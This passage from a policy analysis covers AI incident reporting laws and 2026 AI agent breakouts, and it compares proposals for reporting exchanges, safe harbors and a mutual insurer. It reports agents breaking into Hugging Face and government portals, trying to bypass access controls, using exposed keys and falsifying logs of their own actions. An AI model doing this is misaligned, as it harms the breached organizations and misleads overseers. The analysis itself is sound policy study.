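| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in urgent cases | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Only some cases in which a model deceives its developer |
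| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same, by California's definition | State authorities | 72 hours | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315, from 2027 | Essentially the same | State authorities | 72 hours | Essentially as in California |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, for the most powerful general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules | "Without undue delay" | None |
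| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk AI systems | A "serious incident" | National market surveillance authorities | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | None |

California's definition matters most in the United States because the other two states borrowed it. Sidhu and colleagues quote its four parts, which in plainer words are:

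1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law reserves "catastrophic" for risks on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
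4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception.

Only the fourth part of California's definition of a critical safety incident covers an event that has not yet hurt anyone. The 24-hour deadline applies to critical safety incidents that also pose an imminent danger, so it does not widen the definition. New York first planned to base its reporting rule on much larger harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, but then adopted California's wording.

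Developers send these reports to officials. California exempts the reports from its public-records law and plans to publish only an annual summary, without identifying details, starting in 2027. The EU also requires developers to report to regulators, but not to publish the reports. A developer could meet California's deadline without contacting the organization its model had hacked.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the list of reportable events short, as the Institute of Medicine preferred for hospitals, because officials can analyze a few serious cases properly. But SB 53 is also supposed to inform lawmakers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and says California will need to make sure developers report enough about serious incidents. The law will not generate much evidence if few incidents meet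 its reporting threshold.

### Whether the Hugging Face break-in qualified

According to Fischer and Presta, no AI breakout so far has "clearly met that bar" in the state laws. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was physically injured, so the incident didn't meet the first or third part of California's definition. It didn't meet the second part because the damage was far from catastrophic.

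The fourth part is harder to dismiss. The agents had falsified some records of their own actions. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so the exception for evaluations that elicit deception might not apply. Reasonable people could still disagree about whether the deception was aimed at OpenAI's controls and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer has to judge this first because it has the logs, and a developer that prefers not to report can usually argue that the risk was not high enough.

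The count of more than 80 losses of control in California's lawsuit came from the state's investigation of OpenAI. SB 53 reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had filed any. If it had not, the state learned more from its investigation than from a year of mandatory reporting.

OpenAI reported the break-in to the European AI Office, but lawyers dispute whether it had to. Unauthorized access to a company's datasets does not obviously fit any of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that this guidance is not binding.

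The Act also exempts research, and the agents escaped during a test. The exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays inside a laboratory but is harder to defend for one that reaches another company's servers, since the intrusion was the same for Hugging Face whether or not OpenAI had released the model.

The Commission may be able to avoid both disputes. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission would then enforce the duty to reduce risk, without having to show that OpenAI had broken the duty to report. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act reaches that far.

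### Where the EU inquiry stands

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January.

Other accounts describe the inquiry as further along. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, wrote in October that the AI Office was investigating the two companies, and Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that it had opened an investigation. Sending a company questions about an incident is an investigation in the everyday sense, but a formal proceeding is a separate legal step. The spokesperson's statement is the best evidence that the Commission had not yet taken that step. The difference matters because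 the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales if it finds a violation.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, revealed the requests at a conference in Dublin in October. They covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office sent them after judging that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had breached any EU-based organizations.

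The requests show that a company that decides for itself what to disclose may leave out what a regulator needs. An agreed form, with set fields for dates, affected parties and the safeguards that failed, would reduce that risk for both. The requests are weaker evidence that volunteering information invites questions, though a developer's lawyers might conclude that it does. Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI did, so regulators would have heard of it anyway.

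### Three separate delays

Most of the deadlines in these laws start when the developer discovers an incident, but the people affected have been waiting since it happened. Hoefer points out that the false tip to the Philadelphia police involved at least three separate delays. The other cases did too. A developer has to detect the event, then tell whoever it affected, and then tell the public, unless someone else does so first.

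| Case | Time to detect | Time from detection to telling the affected party | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | Up to 54 days (19 June to 12 August) | At least 29 days (to 10 September) | 13 more days (to 23 September) |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days (18 July to 28 September) | 9 days (to 7 October) | About 2 more days (by 9 October) |
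| Google's Gemini hacks three companies | No date in Fischer and Presta's account | No date in Fischer and Presta's account | Nearly two months in all |
| Anthropic model files 20 visa applications | The filings ran from May to August | Anthropic reported them itself | October |

The Australian case is the best documented because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses to reconstruct the timeline. In the early morning of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent got into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching records of billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September.

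The email went to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours, and staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email. Some of that delay was the agency's fault, but OpenAI could have shortened it by telephoning the agency's security chief or the national cybersecurity office. As in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, information had reached an organization but not the people who could act on it.

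Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York on 23 September, during the United Nations General Assembly, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). The last 13 days of delay are easier to defend than the first 29. Services Australia had to confirm the security hole and close it, and an early announcement could have helped other attackers. In the emails, government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Keeping the breach from Services Australia during the first 29 days protected nobody there, because the agency could not repair a hole it did not know about.

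OpenAI had told Hugging Face much faster, on the day it connected its agents to the break-in. By then, Hugging Face had already announced the attack and gone to the police. In Australia, nobody outside OpenAI seems to have noticed the breach. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it might have stayed undiscovered without the email. Two cases cannot prove that outside pressure explains the difference in speed. But a developer has the least reason to hurry when nobody else knows about an incident, which is also when the affected party most depends on the developer to report it.

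In Philadelphia, slow detection caused most of the delay. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but 81 days passed between the tip and the notice. Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 days, then took another nine to tell the police. On 6 October, during those nine days, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian hearing that the company would have reported a breach of government websites "within a matter of days or sooner" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Nine days may fit that description, but detectives could have spent that time following a false lead.

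Google's model hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Google told the public only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta. Google or the lab may have told the three companies privately during the nearly two months of public silence. If the companies knew from the start, they could have checked their systems and changed their passwords, and the remaining complaint would be that other developers and labs could not learn from the case. Otherwise, the delay would be as serious as the one in Australia.

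The visa case had the mildest consequences. According to Hoefer, the State Department processed none of the 20 incomplete applications that Anthropic's model had filed by mistake, and said the model had not compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, which counts in its favor, because a department that receives incomplete forms might never trace them to an AI test. But the filings continued for at least two months, so Anthropic either had not noticed the first ones or had noticed them and failed to stop the rest.

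### What a deadline would have changed

Even if all three state laws had been in force, none would clearly have required a report in any of these four cases. Nobody was hurt, and the models had not plainly deceived their developers in the way California's definition describes. A report would also have gone to a state office in the developer's own country, so Services Australia would still have had to wait for its email.

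If a law had instead required developers to tell the affected party within 72 hours of detecting any unauthorized access or submission, Services Australia would have heard at least 26 days sooner. That would have cut its wait by almost a third, from 83 days to about 57. The Philadelphia police would have heard six days sooner, which would have cut their wait by only about 7%, from 81 days to 75.

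A deadline that starts at detection also gives careless companies an advantage, because it may never start for a developer that doesn't search its logs. Hospitals' duties to tell patients have the same weakness, but an AI developer has less excuse because it can usually look back through its logs. A reporting law could therefore require developers to search their logs regularly and to include in each report the dates of both the event and its discovery.

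OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for incidents, using roughly 7,000 dedicated processors, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The maximum fine under California's law is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI spends on that review in two days. The fine alone would not persuade a company to pay for a thorough search, though fear of lawsuits and bad publicity might.

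By early October, the search had led OpenAI to tell more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The company found the Australian breach only because the Hugging Face break-in had prompted it to examine earlier tests, a review that no reporting law clearly required.

Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told a hearing they would welcome it. Supporting the idea in principle is easier than agreeing to specific rules, and the companies would probably care more about details such as whether the law covered near misses, who could read the reports and whether a report could be used against them.

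### OpenAI's apology to Australia

OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), on 28 September, five days after Albanese revealed the breach and 47 days after the company documented it. Kwon apologized again in person at the hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The written apology is stronger than most corporate statements in what it admits, explains, repairs and promises, but it came late.

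OpenAI admitted that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to." It also said it should have handled its response better and shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. These statements are admissions of fault as well as expressions of regret, so California's apology law would probably not keep them out of court. OpenAI also spread the responsibility more widely by calling the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" and an "emerging global challenge." That description is partly true, but it does not explain why an agency had to wait a month for an email.

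*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the detailed explanation of the breach. OpenAI had asked an experimental model, without the full safeguards of its public products, to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure, discovered a way into the Medicare statistics service, and looked through technical information and source code while still trying to answer the question. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

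OpenAI also described activity at three other Australian agencies, some of it much less serious. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to bypass access controls and failed. At a Victorian health agency, they used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics, and OpenAI said it was unclear whether these should have been accessible. The failed attempts are near misses, which the EU law does not cover and the state laws mostly leave out. Including them gave other agencies a reason to check their own systems for exposed keys. By the time of the hearing, the number of affected government websites had risen to at least five.

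Kwon told the hearing that the company had waited a month because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the people affected. This is a common and often sincere reason for silence after an accident, but here the wait did not produce a reliable account. The email of 10 September said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. The statement of 28 September said the model had retrieved credentials from Services Australia. If the two statements refer to the same material, the agency spent more than two weeks with mistaken information about which passwords or keys it might need to replace.

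Kwon concluded that it is better to inform people "even with partial information." England's duty of candor already requires hospitals to give patients such an early, partial account. An early notice is more likely to contain mistakes, so the sender should mark which findings are preliminary and must correct any mistakes promptly.

To help repair the harm, OpenAI offered money to help Australian government agencies and essential service providers strengthen their cyber defenses. It also planned a task force, with independent Australian experts, to develop policy recommendations. The money could reduce the damage from future attacks, including those by other companies' agents. The task force is less clearly a form of repair, because it lets the company that caused the breach help propose the rules for disclosing breaches. Its recommendations would be more credible if the independent members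 could publish their own conclusions.

The promises are easier to test. Kwon said OpenAI would immediately notify affected parties of breaches and give them regular updates, review its agents' tests back to November 2025, and monitor new models more closely in training. The company has also added network restrictions, which limit what an agent can reach but don't change what it does when it gets stuck. OpenAI also needs to train its models to report when they cannot finish a task, as with the impossible tasks in the Hugging Face test. Kwon said the share of its computing power devoted to alignment, meaning how well models follow people's intentions, had risen to a "low double-digit percentage," which measures effort rather than results.

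Australian politicians could ask questions because the apology was spoken rather than published in a blog post. The apology did not satisfy everyone. Jo Briskey, who chaired the hearing, called the Medicare breach "utterly unacceptable." Albanese said OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach became public, but his praise did not cover the month before the email. Kwon also advised Australian organizations to invest more in protecting their websites. This was sound advice, but some listeners may have taken it to mean that the breached organization shared the blame.

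OpenAI could let others check its promise of immediate notice without embarrassing the organizations it has contacted. For each of the more than 100 organizations, it could publish the date of the incident, the date OpenAI learned of it and the date it sent the notice, without the organization's name.

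## Proposals to protect companies that report AI incidents

When no law clearly requires a report, an AI developer that discovers an incident must weigh the benefit to others against the risk of fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. Four proposals from the second half of 2026 aim to encourage reporting. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which companies would confidentially pool what they learn from failures. A White House task force has advised federal agencies to be more lenient with companies that report cyberattacks. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends trying out safe harbors alongside stricter reporting laws. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) argues for an insurer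 that AI companies would own jointly.

| | SAFE | White House relief | GovAI's brief | Mutual insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | An exchange with members from across the industry | Federal agencies | Government authorities | The insurer and its other members |
| Who sees the report or its lessons | Reports stay confidential; affected organizations get notice; SAFE may publish tests and guidance | Government and companies share more threat information | Other developers get the lessons | Other members review the incident |
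| Relief from penalties | None | At least 12 months of flexibility from federal regulators | Safe harbors, on trial | None, but the pool helps pay for harm |
| What the protection leaves out | All existing legal duties continue | Probably private lawsuits and state enforcement | Serious cases still get an independent investigation | Regulators can still act |
| Checks on fixes | Guidance that companies can verify for themselves | The company remains responsible | A required plan, with follow-up | The insurer enforces its own standards |

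### An exchange run by the industry

Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, including NVIDIA, Hugging Face, Cisco, Red Hat and CrowdStrike, wrote the first draft of SAFE and opened it for comment on 4 August 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face three weeks earlier. The five companies named as drafters do not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose models caused the best-known incidents of the year.

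A company would send SAFE a confidential report of a security incident or near miss. SAFE would notify affected organizations and look for the controls that failed, whether in the model, its tools, the monitoring, the staff's work or a supplier's product. It could turn the findings into something other companies can use, such as a test, a detection rule or a recommended configuration. Based on the Hugging Face case, for example, a developer could give its own agents an impossible task, like those OpenAI's agents faced, and see whether they report that they can't do it or look for a way around it.

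The draft's sponsors promise "timely notification" of those affected, but how much this helps organizations depends on what counts as timely. OpenAI spent 29 days establishing the facts before it emailed Services Australia, and may have considered that a reasonable time.

SAFE offers no legal safe harbor. Its sponsors say it would respect existing legal, contractual and regulatory obligations, so a regulator could still fine a company that reports an incident, and a victim could still sue it. A court might also order the company to hand over its report, because a private exchange cannot create a legal privilege. American hospitals have stronger protection because a federal privilege covers the reports they send to patient safety organizations, yet only three of those organizations contributed event reports to the national network in 2022. As a voluntary exchange with weaker protection, SAFE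 may struggle to attract reports of embarrassing incidents.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System forwards accident reports to investigators with the names attached and keeps only reports of lesser events confidential. The Linux Foundation cites the system as a model but describes it as a way to analyze flight accidents. SAFE would take reports of both incidents and near misses, so it would promise confidentiality in some cases where NASA's system does not.

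Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations development official, has used NASA's system. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he recalls that another radio call blocked part of a controller's instruction to "remain clear" of controlled airspace. He thought he had been cleared to enter, and briefly clipped the corner of it. He reported the mistake to NASA because it is a public body that cannot punish pilots and has no commercial interest in what they tell it.

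Accascina argues that SAFE lacks a recipient like this. Under the draft, governments and standards bodies could take part only as "non-controlling observers", and no international public institution has a role. He compares SAFE with the internet's system of names and addresses, which the US government began handing to a private body to manage in 1998. He argues that this arrangement did not gain enough international legitimacy until 2016. He wants public bodies such as the OECD to help define incidents and distribute lessons before SAFE's pilot phase ends, because its categories and practices will be hard to change after that. He would not give these bodies a veto or access to confidential reports.

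His rule for disclosure is "reports confidential, lessons public". Any exception should be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The reporting company could correct mistakes and point out real dangers, but could not decide alone whether publication was safe. This is stricter than the terms OpenAI gave METR and Redwood, which let OpenAI remove almost anything not already public. The rule would also let people outside SAFE learn from its members' failures, just as any pilot can read NASA's newsletter. This could protect the members too, because anyone with enough computing power and a downloaded model can repeat a mistake the members already understand, and could harm them by doing so.

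Accascina's rule would be hard to follow when only one company could have had the failure. Readers would still have recognized OpenAI in an account of 1,200 agents attacking Hugging Face if its name had been removed. SAFE could publish the test for impossible tasks without describing the incident behind it. Engineers would then get most of what they need, but the public would learn very little.

### What the White House task force has offered

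In October 2026, the leaders of the task force, formally called the Super Intelligence Force, warned AI companies that late notification, inadequate repairs and failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They had no new rule to back this up, and the task force discussed none at its first official meeting on 15 October. It gave itself 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, the defense official in charge of the reporting system, is to design it to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks", which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

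On 12 November the task force discussed how banks, energy companies, emergency services and other critical infrastructure providers could reveal weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to the Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story. Michael separately reported progress on national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents.

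The task force urged federal agencies to allow at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity weaknesses and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The task force argued that existing security standards may be out of date now that AI has made attackers stronger. It also asked for clearer, less duplicative reporting rules and more protection for infrastructure operators from punitive action by regulators.

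Both accounts describe help for companies that suffer attacks. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a software company's blog post, instead describes the relief as an offer to AI companies and a reversal of October's threat. In the July break-in, Hugging Face was the victim and OpenAI's agents were the attackers. A regulator has good reason to be lenient with a victim whose defenses were adequate until an AI agent defeated them, because it may not have been careless. The case for leniency toward the company that let the agent out is much weaker. If the two better-sourced accounts are right, the task force could be offering relief to victims while still threatening developers, which would not be a reversal.

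Some companies would fall into both groups. OpenAI's agents also compromised OpenAI's own systems, so the company might report itself as the victim of a cybersecurity incident. Agencies would need to decide whether a developer can get relief for an attack by its own model.

None of this was law when the task force met. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), Reuters had described possible approaches, not an adopted rule or new legal protection. On 7 December, Bloomberg reported that the administration planned to send agencies a presidential memorandum with a safe harbor for reports of cyber threats. *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the Bloomberg story, says the safe harbor would cover people and companies that voluntarily report weaknesses or incidents so that others can repair or prevent damage. It would include incidents that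 no law requires them to disclose. A US official said companies would remain responsible for cleaning up and for preventing a recurrence.

In the December account, agencies have 12 months to work out their measures, whereas in November 12 months was the minimum length of the relief. If agencies take the full year, a company that reports in January 2027 may not learn what its report has protected it from until the end of that year, so its lawyers would probably advise it to wait.

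It is unclear whether the relief would affect private lawsuits or state enforcement. The November advice concerned action by federal regulators. 정 describes the December memorandum as broader, aiming to limit legal liability and widen the protection of a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information. But a president's instructions to federal agencies cannot by themselves stop a victim or a state attorney general from suing. California sued OpenAI under state law four days after the November meeting. Few federal rules cover AI incidents, so unless Congress acts, a federal safe harbor would probably remove only one of an AI developer's smaller risks.

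Congress can offer more protection, and to a limited extent it already has. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange technical signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, and protects them from liability for certain kinds of monitoring and sharing. It does not excuse the weak security that let an attacker in. The Act was due to expire on 11 December 2026, and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries wanted Congress to extend it through 2035.

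The relief is also limited to cybersecurity reports. The voluntary incident practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October are broader, but they offer no relief. The Philadelphia incident involved no hacking, so a safe harbor for cybersecurity reports might not have covered Anthropic's report of the false tip.

A separate agreement could provide some of the checks that the relief lacks. According to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), on 3 December the task force and AI company leaders set deadlines for four goals of their nonbinding accord, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month. If those auditors could see a company's incident reports and confirm that it had made the repairs, agencies would have a better reason to be lenient.

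### Safe harbors with stricter rules

In a GovAI brief, Zaheed Kara first describes the weaknesses of current laws. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to share lessons routinely. Although several governments already had reporting laws, the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, the breached companies, government testers and the developers themselves.

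Kara recommends trial safe harbors to encourage early, candid reports, but six of the seven recommendations would place new demands on developers:

- They would have to report near misses.
- The duty would cover models in training, in evaluation and in internal use.
- Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- Developers would have to make it easier to tell whose agent did what. Hugging Face announced its break-in without knowing who was responsible.
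- The rules would say which data developers must keep, so that the logs still exist when someone discovers an incident.
- Developers would have to plan their repairs. Someone would check that they carried them out, and the lessons would go to the rest of the industry.

Together, these rules would give the public something in return for the safe harbor. A developer that reported early might avoid a penalty, but it would have to disclose the cause and fix the fault. A wide reporting duty would also cover incidents that a company might otherwise keep quiet about because nobody was hurt.

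The events before the Hugging Face break-in show how much the reporting deadline would matter. OpenAI found the serious compromise of an internal service on 5 July, two days before hacking tests resumed and six days before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. If the law had covered near misses, California's 15-day deadline would have allowed OpenAI to report as late as 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 8 July. A regulator would then have had only three days before the break-in began to ask why the tests were running again, but OpenAI's staff might have examined the restart more carefully if they had known they would have to explain it.

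Running the safe harbors as a trial is sensible because medicine offers little evidence on whether legal protection makes people more candid. Neither Scheutzow's study nor Florida's experience settled the question, and counting reports alone would not settle it either. The trial's evaluators should also search a sample of logs for incidents that companies did not report, and check how many known faults were repaired within six months. They would then have figures for both shares in the trade-off formula, the share of failures reported and the share of reports acted on.

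### An insurer owned by its customers

A mutual insurer belongs to the people or companies it insures. The oldest in America, the Philadelphia Contributionship, was founded in 1752. Members pay into a pool that covers their losses, so each member can lose money when another is careless.

Dattani and colleagues want frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, to form such an insurer. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared safety research. They argue that liability law is not enough, because courts are slow and poorly equipped to deal with AI, and because most cases end in a settlement drafted by lawyers instead of an expert inquiry into what went wrong. Schwarcz and colleagues' interviews support the second reason, since they found that many lawyers told investigators of cyberattacks not to write a final report. The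 insurer's other members would still want to know an incident's cause, because they would share the cost of the next claim.

Suppose, for example, that five companies have equal shares in the pool and one of them carelessly causes $100 million of damage. Each company pays $20 million, so the other four have a strong reason to find out what happened and insist on a repair. But the careless company also pays only $20 million, when without insurance it would have paid the full $100 million. Unless the insurer then charges that company more or refuses to cover it, the pool could make carelessness cheaper.

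Hospital peer review is a reason for caution about letting rivals review each other's incidents, because reviewers can be too lenient with friends and too harsh with competitors, as in the Astoria case. The leading AI companies are few and compete fiercely. OpenAI would not let METR and Redwood publish more than 30 extracts from its agents' reasoning, and it would presumably be even less willing to show that material to Anthropic or Google. The insurer could instead employ its own investigators and tell members only the cause of an incident and the remedy.

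The members would also share an interest in keeping incidents quiet, because one that becomes public can lead to lawsuits against all of them. Public Citizen and other nonprofits, for example, sued Google and Meta along with the companies that had incidents on their list. Reviewers who answered only to the insurer would resemble Bosk's surgeons, who judged one another strictly but did not answer to patients. Accascina's rule could apply here too, so that claims files stay confidential but the lessons are published.

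A mutual insurer depends on its members being liable for harm. If Congress excused companies that report incidents from paying damages, their money would no longer be at stake and they would have less reason to inspect one another. The Future of Life Institute (2026) instead proposes a model bill that would make a frontier developer strictly liable for catastrophic harm from its model, so victims would not have to prove that the model was defective. If several frontier developers contributed to the harm, a victim could recover full damages from any one of them, and the developers would then divide the damages according to each one's contribution. This liability would give developers a strong reason to insure themselves.

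Strict liability could also make candor less legally risky. Under ordinary negligence law, an engineer's statement that "we should have stopped the test" helps a plaintiff prove fault. Under strict liability, the plaintiff would not have to prove fault, so the statement would matter much less, though a report could still help prove that the model caused the harm. But the bill covers only catastrophes, so it would have made no difference to reports about any of the incidents of 2026.

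### Whether a company is like a pilot

Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, raised an objection that applies to every proposal modeled on aviation. Pilots file reports because they get limited immunity for doing so, and lawmakers would find it hard to offer AI companies the same after a summer in which AI agents escaped. Air traffic controllers can also see an aircraft go off course whether or not the pilot reports it, but a body that relies on AI companies to volunteer evidence can't see what they don't report. Flores cited ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. A firewall caught its escape, and the team running the training first assumed it was an ordinary security problem. They traced it to their own agent only by comparing the firewall's timestamps with their training records, and mentioned the episode as an anecdote in a much longer paper.

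Accascina called this a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists. That is true, but the reply does not explain why a company would report its worst failures.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and identified seven choices that define such a system. The table compares NASA's system with SAFE on each choice.

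| Design choice | NASA's aviation system | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Individuals, to a public agency that cannot punish them | Organizations, to an industry exchange |
| Type of incident | Aviation safety problems | AI security problems |
| Whether harm has occurred | Mostly no; accidents go to investigators | Both incidents and near misses |
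| Enforcement | Voluntary, with a waiver of some penalties | Voluntary, with no waiver |
| Anonymity | NASA removes names after processing | Confidential reports |
| What happens afterwards | Alerts, a public database and a newsletter | Notice to affected organizations, shared tests and guidance |

SAFE copies the goal and confidentiality of NASA's program but changes who reports, who receives the report and what the reporter gains. In NASA's program, those three features made Accascina willing to admit his mistake. The study also discusses mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels together in one design, which suggests that lawmakers could combine SAFE with GovAI's stricter rules. The law could require a company to report serious cases to a regulator and still let it send minor ones to an exchange. Case studies from other industries can suggest such designs, but they can't show how many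 AI companies would report under each.

A waiver of penalties may also be worth less to a large AI company than to a pilot. A pilot who loses a license loses a livelihood, while a fine may be only a small part of what a company loses when an incident becomes public. Suppose a developer finds a break-in that nobody else has noticed and estimates a 20% chance that someone else will discover it. If the break-in became public, the company would pay a $1 million fine, California's maximum per violation, and lose $10 million through lawsuits and lost business.

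| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Report, with no safe harbor | $11 million |
| Report, with the fine waived | $10 million |
| Stay silent | 20% of $11 million, or $2.2 million |

With these invented figures, waiving the fine hardly changes the company's decision about whether to report. To make silence as expensive as reporting, the law would have to add a $39 million penalty for concealment, or the chance of discovery would have to rise to about 91%. A real company might lose more business by hiding an incident than by admitting one. Still, the example suggests that a safe harbor needs heavy penalties for concealment or a way for outsiders to find incidents, such as audits of logs. Scheutzow's results fit this, since hospitals reported more only where failing to report carried a strong penalty.

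A company also makes choices that a pilot does not, such as how fast to develop a model, how many people watch the tests and whether to restart a test after a warning. These choices are usually deliberate, whereas aviation's waiver covers inadvertent violations. The engineer who notices the problem is more like the pilot, but a waiver for the company would not protect that engineer. The company could report an incident, receive its waiver and then dismiss the engineer who had insisted on reporting it.

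### Reports the law already requires

If a developer must report a serious incident within 72 hours, a safe harbor that waives the penalty for the underlying failure can reward it for obeying the law, and may not bring in any additional reports. The planned federal memorandum partly avoids this problem because it concerns voluntary reports and includes incidents that no law requires companies to disclose. Lawmakers who also want to protect mandatory reports could limit relief to companies that meet the deadline and supply the evidence.

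Developers have the opposite worry, that telling one body could trigger a duty to tell another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, already runs a channel through which its members share weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. In NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum advised governments to avoid sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting obligations and deadlines too short for a thorough analysis. The first point is reasonable, because engineers need to ask colleagues elsewhere about a strange result before they know what it is. The second is less convincing after the Medicare breach, where OpenAI waited a month to understand the facts and still may have told the agency something wrong about its credentials. A short first notice followed by a full report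 would allow both early warning and thorough analysis.

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, considers voluntary reports from AI companies insufficient and wants mandatory reporting, with power to investigate serious cases. Events in 2026 support this view. Reuters noted that companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. These delays show that the present mixture of goodwill and threats does little to bring about prompt disclosure. They do not show that a safe harbor would fail, because those companies had none.

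### Whether relief would protect negligence

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, opposes weakening liability while AI systems are finding software flaws faster than ever. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, attacks a Senate bill that would limit lawsuits and state enforcement against major technology firms. Butler is criticizing the bill, not the task force's advice, but the same concern applies to that advice. A company that expects leniency has less reason to spend money on security before anything goes wrong.

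Supporters of relief can answer that liability also has drawbacks. According to the AI Incident Database, product liability may make it harder for companies to collect incidents at all. Many gather user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without the words "harm" or "incident". Engineers can learn from these records, but a company that avoids calling anything an incident may also avoid asking who was hurt.

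Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a more demanding proposal, in which companies get immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. Requiring the audit before an incident could reduce the danger of protecting negligence, because a company would have to show that it had taken sensible precautions and could not gain immunity afterwards with a well-written report. Immunity from private lawsuits would still take compensation away from victims, but they could sue if the safe harbor waived only public fines.

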